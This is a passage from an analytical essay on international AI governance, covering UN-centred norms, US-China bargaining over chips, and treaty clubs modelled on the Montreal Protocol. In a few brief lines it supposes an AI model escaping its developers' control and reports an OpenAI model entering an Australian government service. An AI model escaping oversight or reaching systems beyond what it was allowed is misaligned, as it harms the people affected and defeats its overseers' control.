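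The organisers held six workshops on red lines in five countries and report that the same six areas of risk came up in each, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and weapons of mass destruction. This is encouraging but weak evidence about governments' views, since people who attend such workshops probably favour red lines already.

In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate their risks. He argued that a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and protects no one. He made his November call for a global framework at a summit in Barbados. The framework would include elements such as common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN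 Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the project.

In September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, as Karadeglija reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

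By Finnemore and Sikkink's measure, all this belongs to the first stage. Norm entrepreneurs have won attention. Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Specific texts have much less support. The Paris Call had the backing of six countries on 9 November, and two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government. Both figures are well below 64, a third of the UN's members.

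Winning support from the critical states is a bigger problem than winning support from enough states. Restraint in frontier AI can't achieve much without the United States and China, and Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Advocates can fairly reply that successful norms also looked weak at this stage, but so did the norms that failed.

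### China's UN-centred position

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In December 2024 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI (China Daily, 2024). In July 2025 the government released *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which describes AI as an international public good. Advanced chips and closed models are not public goods in the economists' sense, so the phrase makes more sense as a demand that their owners share them.

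Xi made a similar case in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Renmin University of China (2026), he called for open-source sharing, human control of AI and recognition of the UN's role, and urged all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". The 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization had signed their agreement the day before. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), they agreed to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing.

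Critics suspect that this position mainly serves China. Xi's complaint about national security readily applies to American export controls, and open-source sharing helps Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the new organisation as a push to shape governance outside the UN system, which seems at odds with putting the UN at the centre. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called the organisation more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said few African countries had taken part, although DW counts ten among the founders.

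According to the Oman Observer, Xi says that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country, and that the organisation responds to the call of the Global South. Chinese officials see no conflict between this approach and bilateral talks. In September a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" while repeating that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

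States often adopt norms for selfish reasons, so self-interest doesn't disqualify China's support. Which norm China supports matters more. Under equal access to AI, the United States would give up much more than China would. If China agreed to let outsiders test its own models before release, that would be far better evidence that it supports restraint.

### Why advocates think deals are not enough

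Few advocates of norms oppose talks between the leading powers. Guterres himself has urged the countries at the frontier to exchange information and agree on some common guardrails, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. But advocates think a deal between two governments leaves out most of the people it affects. In June, an OpenAI model entered an Australian government health statistics service, and the planned channel between Washington and Beijing would not have obliged anyone to warn Australia.

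Small states have less influence than an American ally such as Australia. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados complained at the November summit that they often have no say in the rules that affect them. She wants governments to buy a frontier model only if they can cut it off in an emergency. According to allAfrica, 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

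Giving these countries a voice may change what the norm is about. The Barbados summit's call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This may be a reasonable goal, but it does little to slow a race. Advocates would say that poorer countries are unlikely to support restraint unless they also get access. In that case, a universal norm would start to resemble a deal that exchanges access for restraint.

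Advocates also worry that deals lapse when interests change. If China promised safety measures in return for lower tariffs, a dispute over tariffs could end the safety measures too. A norm doesn't expire, and no single country can cancel it. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, but the taboo on using nuclear weapons outlasted both. Deterrence outlasted them too, so it is hard to know how much the taboo has contributed to the non-use of nuclear weapons.

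## The case for bargaining between the leading powers

Advocates of bargaining accept that a deal can lapse, but they still prefer one because neither the United States nor China has much reason to accept a norm on frontier AI without getting something in return. The two countries together have about 90 percent of the computing power that the UN panel counted, so an agreement between them would cover most of the dangerous development for now, even if no other government signed it.

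### Why two states may manage what ten cannot

The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that cooperation is easier among fewer states. States that rely on tit for tat have to identify who cheated, retaliate against that state, and have enough reason to do so. With two states, identifying the cheat is easy, because a state that kept the agreement knows that any violation was the other's. Among ten, a government that learns of a forbidden training run may not know whose it was. Even if it finds out, it may free ride and leave the punishment to others. Punishment is also a public good, because the state that punishes bears the burden and every state benefits.

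Trust is also harder to sustain in a larger group. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state should hold back if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will. Suppose each rival is 90 percent likely to hold back, and restraint fails for everyone if even one state races. A state with one rival can be 90 percent sure that restraint will hold, but a state with nine rivals who choose independently can be only about 39 percent sure (0.9 to the ninth power), so it should race. Real governments watch one another, so 39 percent is probably too low, but each extra state still adds a way for restraint to fail.

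In repeated games, any number of states can in principle sustain cooperation by threatening to end it if one cheats, provided they care enough about the future. But the more states there are, the more they give up by punishing one cheat, and the more tempted they are to forgive the cheat and start cooperating again.

Small numbers make it easier to answer a breach, but somebody has to notice it first.

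### Shared interests without shared values

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic argument for bargaining with an enemy in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes their view that the military relationship with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". They argued that both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway.

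One of Schelling's examples was surprise attack. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them early, so even an entirely selfish enemy would benefit from helping it feel secure. Similarly, Americans would be safer if Chinese laboratories tested their models well, because a Chinese model that escaped its developers' control could damage American networks too.

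Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November 2026, the Trump administration's own statement of the approach, has a similar logic. He conceded that the two countries' interests would sometimes differ and called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", The Straits Times reported. He said the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to the first of Schelling and Halperin's shared interests. He stressed that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Frequent meetings matter to the theory because each is another chance to return a favour or punish a breach.

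Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) noted that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for "reciprocity" at the same dinner. He and Bessent may have meant different things by it. Bessent wanted the United States to depend less on Chinese goods, while Xie emphasised what both countries would gain from cooperation.

Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, China might make concessions in return for limits on American AI. But the leading country also has the most to lose from limits, and Trump has ruled out slowing down, so any bargain would have to offer the United States something it wants more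 than rapid AI development.

### How issue linkage works

Negotiators can sometimes compensate a power for accepting limits on AI by offering it something outside AI. This is issue linkage, which means joining unrelated matters in one bargain so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. Suppose that limits on power A's AI training would leave A worse off by 2 and power B better off by 5, and that a tariff cut by B would leave B worse off by 3 and A better off by 4. Neither would make its concession alone, but if they make both, A gains 4 and loses 2, B gains 5 and loses 3, and each comes out ahead by 2.

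| | B cuts the tariff | B keeps the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits its training** | A 2, B 2 | A −2, B 5 |
| **A does not limit its training** | A 4, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

The deal's weakness shows in the top right of the table. If B withdraws the tariff cut, A loses 2 from limits that bring it nothing, so it no longer has a reason to keep them. This is true even if the risk to B's safety has not changed since the two sides signed, because A accepted the limits to help its exporters.

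Linkage creates another prisoner's dilemma, because each side would do better by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back. Repetition can help here, as it did before. If each side threatens to end the bargain for good after a breach, A will keep its word as long as the chance of another round is above 50 percent. B has more to gain by cheating (5 instead of 2), so it will keep its word only if that chance is above 60 percent.

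The bargain could fail even if both governments were honest. If AI became more profitable and A lost 5 from the limits instead of 2, A would want to leave even though B had kept every promise. A linked deal depends on the value of both items staying roughly the same, and the value of AI has kept changing. Trading AI limits for AI limits would at least remove the tariff from the calculation, but this is possible only if each side wants restraint from the other.

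The trade truce between the United States and China shows how a dispute can spread. The two governments had exchanged tariff cuts for rare earth supplies, among other things. According to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found that China's rare earth exports to the United States were still about 75 percent below their level before the controls. In early November, the US trade representative pressed China to keep its commitments on minerals and farm purchases, while China complained about American trade restrictions.

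The American chip restrictions followed on 16 November. China had an obvious way to retaliate, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls. If the truce had also limited training, a dispute about rented computing power could have put that limit at risk.

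### Deals without a strategy

In *The Age of Kleptocracy*, the political scientists Cooley and Nexon (2026) object to "transactional bundling", in which the Trump administration combines diplomacy, commercial contracts and arrangements that benefit the president's associates in packages too large and vague for anyone to scrutinise. They go further than most critics by arguing that private enrichment is the main purpose of these deals. They do not object to bargaining itself, and point out that states have always made concessions in return for benefits and that earlier presidents sought investment pledges alongside diplomatic agreements.

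Their main example on chips is the agreement with the United Arab Emirates. They write that Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff helped to bring about a deal that lifted restrictions on selling advanced chips to a technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser. Around the same time, an investment firm that Tahnoon also chairs bought $2 billion of a cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial, whose founders include Witkoff, Trump and several of their sons. The White House said that Witkoff was not directly involved in brokering the chip deal, and World Liberty said he had never used his government position to benefit the company. The timing is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that one deal was made in exchange for the other.

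Bundling and issue linkage can look much the same from outside because both join unrelated matters, but they differ in who gains. Suppose A loses 2 and gains only 1 from a deal that also gives its negotiators a private benefit. They may sign it even though their country loses. A's next government would then have little reason to keep the agreement, and if B expects this, it has less reason to rely on the deal.

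*A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) applies the idea of bundling to technology policy. She writes that officials under Biden had the clear aim of keeping as large a lead over China as possible, and pursued it through detailed rules that companies and allies could plan around. She thinks the second Trump administration is selling access to chips without deciding what the sales are for. Officials now consider exports to China case by case, so each sale is a negotiation and companies have more reason to lobby. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025.

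She also worries about the agencies that enforce the rules. In January 2026 the administration pushed out the head of a Commerce Department office responsible for keeping Chinese technology out of American supply chains, and other key staff left or moved. Bauerle Danzman argues that this was deliberate, because commitments that officials make through a formal process are hard to trade away later. That is inconvenient for a dealmaker, but it is also why a foreign government might believe the commitments. Cooley and Nexon similarly think that a professional civil service made treaties more credible by keeping policy steady from one president to the next. They cite a report that the National Security Council's staff fell from around 350 under Biden to fewer than 100. An AI agreement with inspections would need more officials of this kind.

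Allies matter because the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and nearly 30 percent of its sales go to Chinese customers. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch government should keep giving up sales to support restrictions that Washington itself relaxes for a share of the revenue. She adds that South Korea, which could have bought chips fairly freely under Biden's export rule, now faces conditions such as investing in American data centres.

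The administration's defenders reply that it was the older policy that lacked a strategy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a June 2026 speech (*Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*) that America had opened its market without conditions and that other countries had used the resulting dependence against it. He called reciprocity "the basis of durable cooperation" and said that the benefits of partnership with the United States were "no longer unconditional". On this view, asking South Korea for investment is fair, and an ally that gives something in return has more of a stake in the relationship. Bessent also promised partners clarity and said that sanctions should be targeted and tied to strategy.

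This is a reasonable defence of hard bargaining with governments. It works less well for the H20 and H200 sales, because China was not a party to them. The speech also does not address the charge of enrichment. An advocate of bargaining could accept most of the critics' points and still want a deal with China, as long as its terms were published and there were enough officials to enforce them.

### Chips as a bargaining item

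Chips are an obvious thing for the United States to offer. Jyh-An Lee, a law professor in Hong Kong, told CNN that they may be the most valuable asset in which it still has an advantage. But Trump's cabinet has disagreed about whether to sell them to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales, as did Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, while Bessent has been more hawkish, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

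The case for selling American chips to China is that if Chinese developers build their systems around them, the United States can threaten to cut off the next delivery. Supporters also argue that refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market and a reason to improve. Trump made this second argument when he said that if Americans do not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Bauerle Danzman is critical but thinks the debate is legitimate.

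China's behaviour casts some doubt on the argument. Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200 as it tried to build its own supply of chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind. If China has decided not to depend on American chips, it will not buy enough of them to give Washington much influence.

Those who would withhold chips argue that scarcity makes them worth bargaining over. As long as China is short of computing power, an offer to relax the controls has value, and the American lead that Bessent credits with bringing China to the table lasts longer. The main objection is that the shortage may not last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are weakening the controls, and that success in AI increasingly depends on deploying models as well as training the largest ones.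 It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals, but accepts that the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing resources. If the controls are losing their value, the United States should trade them soon, though negotiating in a hurry tends to produce worse terms.

Renting out computing power preserves more bargaining leverage than selling chips. Once a chip is running in a Chinese data centre, the seller cannot take it back and can only threaten to withhold future chips, repairs and software updates, whereas the owner of rented computing power can switch it off. A government that wanted to keep its leverage could therefore rent out computing power, or deliver chips in instalments and check compliance before each one. After the last instalment, however, it would have no more deliveries to withhold.

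A government can also give away access for too little in return. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that overly generous deals with Gulf states would deprive Washington of leverage, and that trading advanced chips for soybean purchases would be a poor use of that leverage. It argued for asking the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries instead. It also expressed doubt that the State and Commerce Departments could handle dozens of such negotiations, since brokering a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had taken months.

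The United States has already given China access to the H200 chip. It would have to withdraw that access, as it did with rented computing power on 16 November, before it could offer to restore it in return for a concession. But the Chinese foreign ministry called the November restrictions a typical case of economic coercion, and each such reversal strengthens the argument in Beijing that China should make its own chips.

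Offering chips in exchange for restraint also gives a state more of what it would need to break its promise, whereas a tariff cut does not. The danger would be smaller if the seller could keep track of the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised locations. These checks would make a secret data centre harder to equip, though they would not reveal what the chips are computing.

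Congress may also limit what Trump can offer. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and CNN reports that they want tighter controls on technology exports. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether a December promise of chips would still hold in the spring.

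## The case for clubs that reward members and penalise outsiders

The chips that the United States might trade to China could instead go to any government that accepts a set of safety rules. Advocates of clubs point out that a norm does little to restrain a government that never accepted it, and that a deal between two powers places no obligations on other governments. A club puts governments that stay outside at a disadvantage. Most of the theory comes from environmental economists, who wanted to know why governments had protected the ozone layer so much more successfully than the climate.

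### Why treaties stay small

No court can force a state to join a treaty or stay in one. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps because it would be worse off if it left or cheated. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a version simple enough to work through by hand.

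Suppose each of 100 identical countries can either act (by restraining dangerous AI development, say) or do nothing. A country that acts gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. Acting alone leaves it 2.5 worse off, so no country acts alone. If all 100 act, each receives 100 and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 96.5.

Suppose these countries can sign a treaty. Barrett assumes that the signatories choose whatever is best for them as a group and always keep their word. If only three signed, they would not act, because each would gain 3 and lose 3.5. If four signed, they would act, and each would end up with 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver would fall from 0.5 to 0, so it stays. A fifth country would get 1.5 by joining (5 minus 3.5) but gets 4 by staying out, because the four will act without it. The treaty therefore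 stops at four members, who get 0.5 each, while the 96 outsiders get 4 each.

A tougher threat doesn't help, because Barrett counts only threats that the remaining members would want to carry out. If all 100 countries had joined and promised to abandon the treaty as soon as one left, no country that believed the promise would leave. But after a departure, the other 99 would get 95.5 each by keeping the treaty and nothing by abandoning it, so they would keep it.

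In general, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost of acting divided by the benefit. If acting cost 99.5 instead of 3.5, all 100 countries would join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concluded that states can sustain full cooperation among many countries only when the total gains are small. He assumed that states never break treaties, so a stronger norm of keeping promises would not change this result, and international law has no norm that obliges a state to sign a treaty in the first place.

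The model's result is less discouraging for AI than it looks, because four countries might be enough if they were the right four. The model also assumes that countries cooperate either fully or not at all. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, let members cooperate partly and found that a coalition could start small and become large. They also found a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

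### What a penalty changes

Suppose each member now imposes a penalty of 0.05 on every outsider, perhaps by restricting trade. A country's own action costs it 3.5 and brings it a benefit of 1, so it saves 2.5 by staying out but loses 0.05 for each member.

| Others already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no penalty | Payoff from staying out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
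| 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 60 | 57.5 | 60 | 57 |
| 99 | 96.5 | 99 | 94.05 |

If 50 other countries have joined, a country breaks even by joining, and Barrett assumes that a country joins if doing so leaves it no worse off. If more than 50 others have joined, it is better off joining. Once every country has joined, none faces the penalty.

Below 50, though, the penalty is too weak, and the group still shrinks to four. This is much like the stag hunt. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, found the same when countries decide separately whether to make trade depend on a public good. At best, the countries face a coordination game and can't rely on reaching the better outcome.

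Treaties deal with this by setting a minimum number of members before they take force. If the minimum is 51, a government can sign early without risk, because it owes nothing until 50 others have signed too. Once the treaty is in force, the penalty gives the remaining governments a reason to join. The minimum has to be high enough, and Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, criticised the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for setting it too low.

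Kyoto also had no penalty for outsiders, and its penalty for members was weak. Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a country which emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own limit for that period, so it could insist on one high enough to cancel the penalty.

The table leaves out the trade that members also lose when they penalise outsiders. Barrett notes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

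### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of a club that worked is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later about two dozen governments signed the protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It could take effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, and it did so in January 1989.

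The treaty banned trade with non-parties in CFCs and, later, in products that contained them. A country that wanted to keep buying CFCs, or selling refrigerators that used them, had to join. Brack describes an exception for countries that stayed out but met the limits and submitted data to prove it. Members would trade normally with these countries, so the ban penalised countries more for their conduct than for not joining.

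Brack adds that the negotiators later disagreed about the ban's purpose. Some had wanted to maximise participation, while others had mainly wanted to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The second purpose helped the first, because protecting their own industries gave members a selfish reason to enforce the ban. Barrett thinks this is why outsiders believed the threat, and by his account members never had to carry it out.

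The Montreal Protocol let poorer countries make each cut about ten years later than rich ones, but required them to reach the same end point. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* stresses that both groups had binding, measurable commitments with deadlines. In 1990 the parties added a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones for the cost of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for financial help.

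The chemical industry also changed sides. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation in the 1970s. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American rules began to look unlikely, because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported international limits. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Barrett observes that the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make their replacements, and that the treaty created a market for those replacements while closing the one for CFCs.

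Governments also had unusually strong reasons to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country followed. Barrett argued in 1998 that every industrial country would have wanted to ban these chemicals even if it acted alone. If so, rich countries were not in a prisoner's dilemma. The trade ban and the fund mainly influenced poorer countries, and factories that might otherwise have moved there.

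Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls. They also tightened it repeatedly, adjusting and amending it seven times in its first eleven years. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), by early 2022 the level of ozone-depleting substances in the mid-latitude stratosphere had fallen just over halfway from its peak to its 1980 level. A scientific assessment for the UN that year projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

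### How CFC-11 came back, and went away again

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. They should have been falling, since countries were reporting almost no production. Some Chinese foam makers then admitted to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

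The Chinese government inspected foam factories, seized the gas and closed illegal plants. By 2019, emissions from eastern China and worldwide had dropped back to roughly their earlier levels.

The trade ban played no part in this, because China was a member and its government was not openly defying the treaty. Foreign scientists caught the cheating because CFC-11 drifts across borders, but they took about six years to notice it and trace its source. Illegal trade also continues. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) recommended that governments consider import quotas, a permit for every shipment and closer tracking of goods in transit.

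### Which of these conditions AI lacks

Some of the Montreal Protocol's features would carry over to AI quite well, though other conditions that helped it succeed are missing. Members that refused to sell chips to a reckless country would be protecting themselves as well as punishing it, so the threat would be credible, as the ban on trading CFCs with non-members was. Governments could also tighten the treaty as they learn more.

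Above all, a club needs its members to agree that acting is worthwhile. A government that accepted the skin cancer figures could see that banning ozone-depleting chemicals would pay for itself. No government has comparable figures for AI risk, and Trump has ruled out slowing AI development.

AI also lacks a good substitute. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but a country that delays a more powerful model goes without whatever that model would have done. A substitute is conceivable for some risks. A well-tested model may be nearly as useful to customers as a badly tested one, and a company that is good at testing might welcome a rule that shut out less capable competitors, much as DuPont did. This reasoning applies to rules about how to build and release models, but not to a rule against building the most powerful ones.

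Grace periods like the Montreal Protocol's would be dangerous for AI. Rich countries could give poorer ones ten extra years to phase out CFCs because the delay gave nobody a military advantage. Even two extra years might be enough for a country behind in AI to take the lead. A fund would not help much either, since the countries whose restraint matters most are rich enough not to need one.

Finally, customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs. The negotiators at Montreal also planned to ban products made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as electronic parts cleaned with them, but experts judged this impracticable and the parties never adopted it. Most products of AI would be hard to check for the same reason, because a drug or a piece of software looks the same whether or not the model that helped to design it came from a careful laboratory.

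### Climate clubs

Some economists have proposed a cruder penalty to avoid this problem. William Nordhaus, in *Climate Clubs* (2015), suggested that members agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff's only purpose would be to make staying out expensive, so it would not depend on how much carbon went into each product, and officials would need to know only where the goods came from.

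Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions substantially was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, nearly every region joined when the tariff was a few percent. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 percent tariff left most of the world outside. Barrett and Dannenberg summarise his result as full cooperation, partial cooperation or none, depending on the values used in the model. A small penalty can persuade nearly every government to accept a modest commitment, but a demanding commitment needs a penalty that governments may be unwilling to impose.

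Barrett also objected in 2008 that countries facing blunt trade penalties may ask who gave the members the right to decide what they ought to do, and may retaliate and start a trade war if they think the demand unfair. Governments have so far been cautious. The G7 launched the Climate Club in 2022 without the tariffs. *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements* notes that scholars often treat such clubs as a promising idea with no real examples yet, but it looks for hidden ones among environmental treaties that contain trade provisions.

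### Certifying countries for AI

The most detailed proposal for an AI club is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues. They propose an international organisation that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's regulators enforce them. The organisation would certify countries (or other jurisdictions), not companies or models. Each member would then pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and banning exports of specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

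Trager and colleagues modelled their scheme for certifying countries on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines but cannot punish those that fail. The United States, however, can stop a country's airlines from opening new routes to American airports if it finds that country's supervision inadequate. Inspectors certifying countries would deal with governments, so they would not need to enter every laboratory and learn its secrets. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so an army could run a dangerous training project without affecting its country's certificate.

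The import ban is the weaker of the two rules. It requires officials to know which goods involved uncertified AI, the same "made with" problem that negotiators could not solve at Montreal. Officials could presume that all goods from an uncertified country involved it, but by now that would come close to banning all of that country's exports. Few governments would do that even to a country as small as Barbados, and almost none could afford to do it to China.

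Controls on chips are easier to enforce because only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines that print them. Cullen O'Keefe proposed a club on this basis in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with one another, and use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting them.

In the example of the 100 countries, concentrated chip supply removes the need for 50 members. If the few countries that control the chips can impose a penalty of 2.5 by themselves, joining is worthwhile for every other country, however many have already joined. That is an advantage over tariffs, but the penalty works best on countries with no chip industry of their own, which are unlikely to build a frontier model soon. China is reducing its exposure to the penalty by replacing foreign chips with its own. The United States is the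 main supplier, so the other members would have little to withhold from it except Dutch machines and Taiwanese or South Korean manufacturing, and those members depend on American technology and protection.

The US came closest to this design with Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump later scrapped. Some data centre operators could have bought more chips by meeting conditions on access and security, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Those conditions mainly aimed to keep chips and models from unauthorised users, so a buyer with good security could have qualified even if its engineers were reckless.

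### Pax Silica as a club

Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and mineral supplies, is the nearest existing thing to an AI club. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that the group divides America's partners into allies and clients. Allies help to make the technology and tie their industries, finances and security to one another. Clients can buy chips, models and services, but Washington sets the terms, and allies would get supplies first in a crisis.

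At first the group seemed to choose members for their contribution to the most advanced chips, which is how Elcano explained India's absence from the founding group. By June 2026 India, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan had joined, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Neither Costa Rica nor Kazakhstan makes anything as hard to replace as a Dutch lithography machine, so the line between allies and clients is now less clear.

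Members of the US-led Pax Silica initiative expect real benefits. When the United Arab Emirates joined in January, its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, said it would be able to fast-track investments through the American committee that screens foreign buyers. He also spoke of access to technology "that a lot of countries do not have", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026). The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is vaguer. In it, members say only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology.

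Membership of Pax Silica carries no AI safety condition. The declaration calls trustworthy systems essential to security and prosperity, but it sets no standard for them, assigns nobody to check them and has no procedure for expelling a member. It doesn't require testing before release or limit what anyone may train. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from the June summit in Washington, instead supports "pro-innovation regulation". Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said at the time that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Signing that statement did not make a country a member, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* notes of Bahrain.

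The newest text comes slightly closer to a safety condition. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together, and defined sensitive technologies partly by the risks their "misuse" could pose to the signatories' security. One of five proposed working groups would cover AI security and resilience, and a government could raise a safety condition there. But the text is mostly about theft, hostile control and economic coercion.

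China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI a shared asset of humanity and opposed "forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others" (The Tribune, *US forms Pax Silica with allies*). If Pax Silica were a safety club, leaving China out would be justified only while China failed to meet the club's standard. Pax Silica has no such standard, so China cannot qualify by behaving well, as a country outside the Montreal Protocol could.

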